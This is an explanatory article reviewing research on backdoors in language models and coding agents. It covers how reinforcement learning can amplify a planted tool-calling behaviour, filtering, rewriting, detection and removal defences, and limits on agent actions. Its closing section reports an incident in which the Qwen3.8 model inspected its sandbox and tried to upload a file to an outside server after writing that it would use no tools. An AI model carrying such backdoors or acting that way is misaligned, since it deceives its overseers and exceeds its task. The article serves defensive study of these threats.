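Two larger increases occurred during reinforcement learning, both in tests where the trigger came as early as possible in the task. The success rate rose from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, and from 34% to 42% for the strengthened backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. Other models showed no such increase, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increases would happen again.

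At 30 billion parameters, the original clean model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard set of software tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. Later clean training did not repair this damage, and a developer who compared the two models would notice it.

A backdoor did survive later training in another experiment on coding agents, *Kerkoporta* (2026). Planting the backdoor made models of 4 and 9 billion parameters worse at ordinary tasks. This lost performance was the most visible sign that something was wrong with the models, but a short period of the developer's own clean reinforcement learning restored most or all of it and left attack success almost unchanged. On one set of command-line tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 57.8%, not counting tasks that ran out of time, compared with 51.3% for the original clean model.

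### When reinforcement learning rewards the backdoor

Reinforcement learning can change a behaviour only if the behaviour affects the rewards. Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both used a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each task several times and training makes the better answers more likely. In the version that Hu and colleagues used, each answer's score is its own reward $r_i$ minus the average reward of the other $n-1$ answers to the same task:

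$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If the trigger never occurs in the training tasks, none of the answers shows the planted behaviour, so no score rewards or penalises it. That fits the small changes in the experiments above.

Later training can strengthen a planted behaviour if the behaviour appears during that training and helps the model succeed. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, the open Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, they did so in at most 0.2% of tests. The models then went through reinforcement learning with clean data, clean rewards and a clean training program. Consulting the tool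 earned more reward than the models' own attempts because the tool can always give correct answers. Afterwards, the models consulted it in 40% to 98% of tests on tasks like those in training, and in 13% to 30% of tests on held-out tasks.

An invented example shows how such a rare behaviour can become common. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 16 times. The one attempt that uses the tool is right, as are 3 of the 15 unaided attempts. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15. The attempt that used the tool scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, while the unaided attempts average about −0.05, so training favours the tool over the model's own reasoning. Even if the model uses the tool in only one of every thousand attempts, it will do so about 16 times over 1,000 such tasks, and each use makes the next more likely.

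A developer who tested these models before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. But the attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data and the model has to be able to reach the attacker's tool during training. Zhang did not show that poisoned web pages in the pretraining data could start the same process.

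Zhang also found that the tool's answers during reinforcement learning gave the models biases, such as a preference for certain brands. These biases remained in the finished models even when they made no tool calls, so disconnecting the tool before release would not be enough to remove them.

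## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they work?

Ordinary post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so developers need defences built for the purpose. The earliest they can act is before training, when they could still find and delete the poisoned text.

### Filtering the data

Developers can favour sources whose origin they know and check files against published hashes, as Carlini and colleagues proposed. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when extracting text from web pages, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare two snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changes to it could protect most of them. Graf and colleagues did not test these measures, and removing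 every comment would discard a lot of harmless text.

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. If an attack needs $k$ documents in the final corpus and the filter has recall $r$, the attacker has to supply

$$\frac{k}{1-r}$$

documents. With $k=250$, as in the gibberish experiments, that means 2,500 documents at 90% recall and 25,000 at 99%. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, as researchers once assumed, the same 90% recall would raise the number for the largest model from about 155,000 to 1.55 million. The fewer documents an attack needs, the closer to perfect the filter has to be, which is why Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can be enough. A stricter filter catches more poison but also throws away more clean text.

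However, gibberish is fairly easy to recognise. Hu and colleagues instead used prose in the style of texts such as changelogs and forum answers, which was much harder to spot, but the attack needed far more documents to work.

### Rewriting the data

A developer can also rewrite every example instead of deciding which ones to delete. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) do this to fine-tuning data with a method they call open-book benign rewriting. For each example, a search tool finds the most similar examples in a trusted, harmless collection. A language model then rewrites the original example using these trusted examples and some safety instructions. The developer trains only on the rewritten versions. In closed-book rewriting, the model gets the instructions but no trusted examples.

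Halloran and Bhatt tested the method on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with five backdoor attacks that unlock harmful answers. The running times below cover rewriting, training and testing for one of the attacks on the largest model:

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40.2% | 5.3 |
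| CleanGen, which screens each token as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |
| CROW, a modified form of fine-tuning | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 71.5% | 4.7 |

The paper's main result is that open-book rewriting lowers attack success by a relative 51% compared with earlier defences, but that average includes several defences that barely worked. Compared with CleanGen, the best of them, the reduction is about 37%, and CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models. However, CleanGen is much slower and has to run every time the model answers, while a developer rewrites the data only once.

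Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding trusted examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but they don't show by how much. In practice, the backdoor still worked in about three of every ten triggered tests. The method also left a lot of damage from poison without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on data with 2% malicious examples, it complied with 72%. Rewriting the data before training reduced this only to 33%.

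The poisoned answers in these tests were openly harmful, which gives a rewriter something to recognise. Graf and colleagues tried rewriting on less obvious poison. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned web pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, a technique for improving noisy web text that wasn't designed as a defence. They then checked how often the poison was still there:

| Poison | What they looked for | Share of documents that kept it |
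|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

By the same formula as for filters, an attacker would have to supply about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive, but only 383 planted claims for 250 to survive. Graf and colleagues checked only the text and didn't train models on it, so they didn't measure how much of a backdoor would remain. Their triggers were also meaningless strings, which a paraphrase naturally drops. A company name would probably survive more often because it has a meaning in its sentence.

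### Searching a finished model for its trigger

People who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that began in 2020, therefore concentrated on the models themselves. In the programme's final report, dated January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to detect a backdoor.

One defence is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. This is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

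The other is trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion. When an attacker plants a backdoor, the trigger stays fixed and training changes the weights. Trigger reconstruction keeps the weights fixed and varies the trigger:

$$\hat t=\arg\min_{t}\sum_{x}\ell(x\oplus t,\,y^*;\theta)$$

In a typical version for language models, the defender guesses a planted behaviour $y^*$, such as complying with a harmful request. To find a trigger, the defender adds an arbitrary phrase $t$ to a set of prompts and measures the loss on the guessed answer. The defender then estimates which token replacements would reduce the loss most, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting phrase is tested on new prompts. If a short phrase reliably produces the behaviour, the model may have a backdoor.

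Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs a lot of computing power. It can also raise false alarms by finding a natural trojan, a real weakness that nobody planted.

Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The search in the formula covers only strings, and it fails if the defender guesses the wrong $y^*$.

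### Probing internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. The defender runs the model on examples of normal and suspicious behaviour and records the activations. The classifier then learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for the suspicious examples and low for the normal ones. The defender can compute this sum for every new prompt and stop the model if it gets too high.

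Halloran and Bhatt cite early work at Anthropic in which such probes could detect backdoored behaviour, and a later study that found the detection was brittle and depended heavily on the poisoning rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no triggered examples to train on and has to use a substitute.

A probe meant to detect a trigger can also learn to use clues in the surrounding text. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a particular trigger had appeared in an agent's work. Probes retrained on only the text before the trigger still did better than chance, so the original probes' accuracy did not come entirely from the trigger.

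### How often is an alarm right?

Zeng and colleagues mainly study an attack that uses no poisoned data. Someone with access to a finished model's weights rewrites fewer than ten neurons so that the model produces a chosen command when its input contains a trigger. The researchers also built a detector that looks for the unusual neurons the attack leaves behind. It flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

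These rates sound good, but their usefulness depends on how common altered models are. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a download site is altered. Of 100,000 models, 100 are altered and the detector flags about 91 of them. It also flags about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really is altered is therefore

$$\frac{0.914\times 0.001}{0.914\times 0.001+0.097\times 0.999}\approx 0.93\%$$

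More than 99% of the alarms are false. A flag still raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 0.93%, which justifies a closer look at the model, but not a ban. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 0.09% of clean models, and a test on 31 clean models can't establish a rate that low. The true false-positive rate, measured here at 9.7%, could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

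Zeng and colleagues also had two leading language models inspect each model's weights for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the 114 altered models and wrongly flagged only 1 of the 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean models. At the same assumed base rate, about 7% of the models it flagged would be altered. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 96 of the clean models as clean, but also judged 47 of the altered ones to be clean.

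The altered models were all made by applying one kind of edit to three original models. Training on poisoned data can spread small changes across many weights, so the detector may not work on backdoors planted that way.

Zeng and colleagues also recommend that developers sign their models cryptographically. A signature shows who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. It would still be valid if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages.

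### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Clean fine-tuning data lack the attacker's trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* gets around this problem by planting a second backdoor with a trigger that the defender knows. In the main experiments, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 examples in which the known trigger unlocks harmful answers, then on 200 examples in which the same trigger leads to a refusal. If both backdoors depend on the same mechanism inside the model, removing the planted one should weaken the attacker's.

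To check whether they do, the researchers measured how a trigger changes the activations $h$ at a given layer, averaged over many prompts:

$$\Delta(t)=\underset{x}{\text{average}}\,\big[h(x\oplus t)-h(x)\big]$$

They compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, pairs of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Pairs of different types, such as a random string and a literary style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may arise because the triggers produce similar answers.

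These are the attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where BEEAR is an earlier removal method:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Literary style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

With the random string, BEEAR reduced the model's score for helpful answers from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, while the score after the dummy method was 5.44. The dummy method lowered a Mistral model's score by about half a point. Each attack success rate comes from 99 prompts, so 1.0% corresponds to one prompt.

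The method's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers. A defender could plant dummies for many possible behaviours, but this would take more computation and might make the model worse. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to evade the method.

The researchers could confirm that the backdoor was gone because they had its trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean.

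### Limiting what an agent can do

Whatever its trigger is, a backdoored agent has to act to attack a computer. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control the agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. One control is least privilege, which gives the agent only the files, passwords and network access its task requires. Another is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run programs without reaching anything outside. The system can also wait for a person's approval before taking risky actions.

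All of these make an agent less useful. Without network access, it can't install software or look up documentation. Someone has to work out which permissions each task requires, and a mistake either blocks the work or leaves a security gap. Approval takes up people's time, which matters because agents now run unattended for hours. If an agent issues 500 commands overnight and each takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes about 83 minutes. Asking only about risky commands takes less time, but then the system needs a reliable way to identify them.

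A human reviewer may also approve the attack. In Hu and colleagues' most successful experiment, the planted command looked like a normal software installation, so a busy reviewer could easily let it through. A list of approved servers would stop such a command more reliably.

These limits don't stop a backdoor that affects only the model's answers, such as a bias towards one company. A coding agent working in a sandbox could also write a security flaw into code that the developer later releases.

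### The Qwen upload attempt

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in October 2026 in which a sandbox stopped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, from sending a file to a storage server in Beijing. The model may or may not have had a backdoor. Just before the attempt, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

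According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Qwen3.8 was asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. It instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were available and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a file containing only a short test string, but the upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

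Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought the latter more likely. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had not commented by the next day. Cohere sells models that companies can run on their own servers, so it benefits from doubts about a free competitor.

The strongest evidence against a simple backdoor comes from *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), in which the security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times. Each replay began partway through the upload command and let the model fill in the destination (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. If someone had trained it to send data to one particular server, that server's address should have come up far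 more often. But the replays began after the model had started the upload, so they can't show why it did so or how often it would.

Cohere also found that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that the model wrote a normal rule when given the same prompt again. Neither fact rules out a backdoor. A backdoor with a rare trigger would also appear rarely across a large set of tests, and Hu and colleagues' weaker backdoors rarely appeared even when the trigger was present. If the chance of an upload on this prompt is one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to find what causes it.
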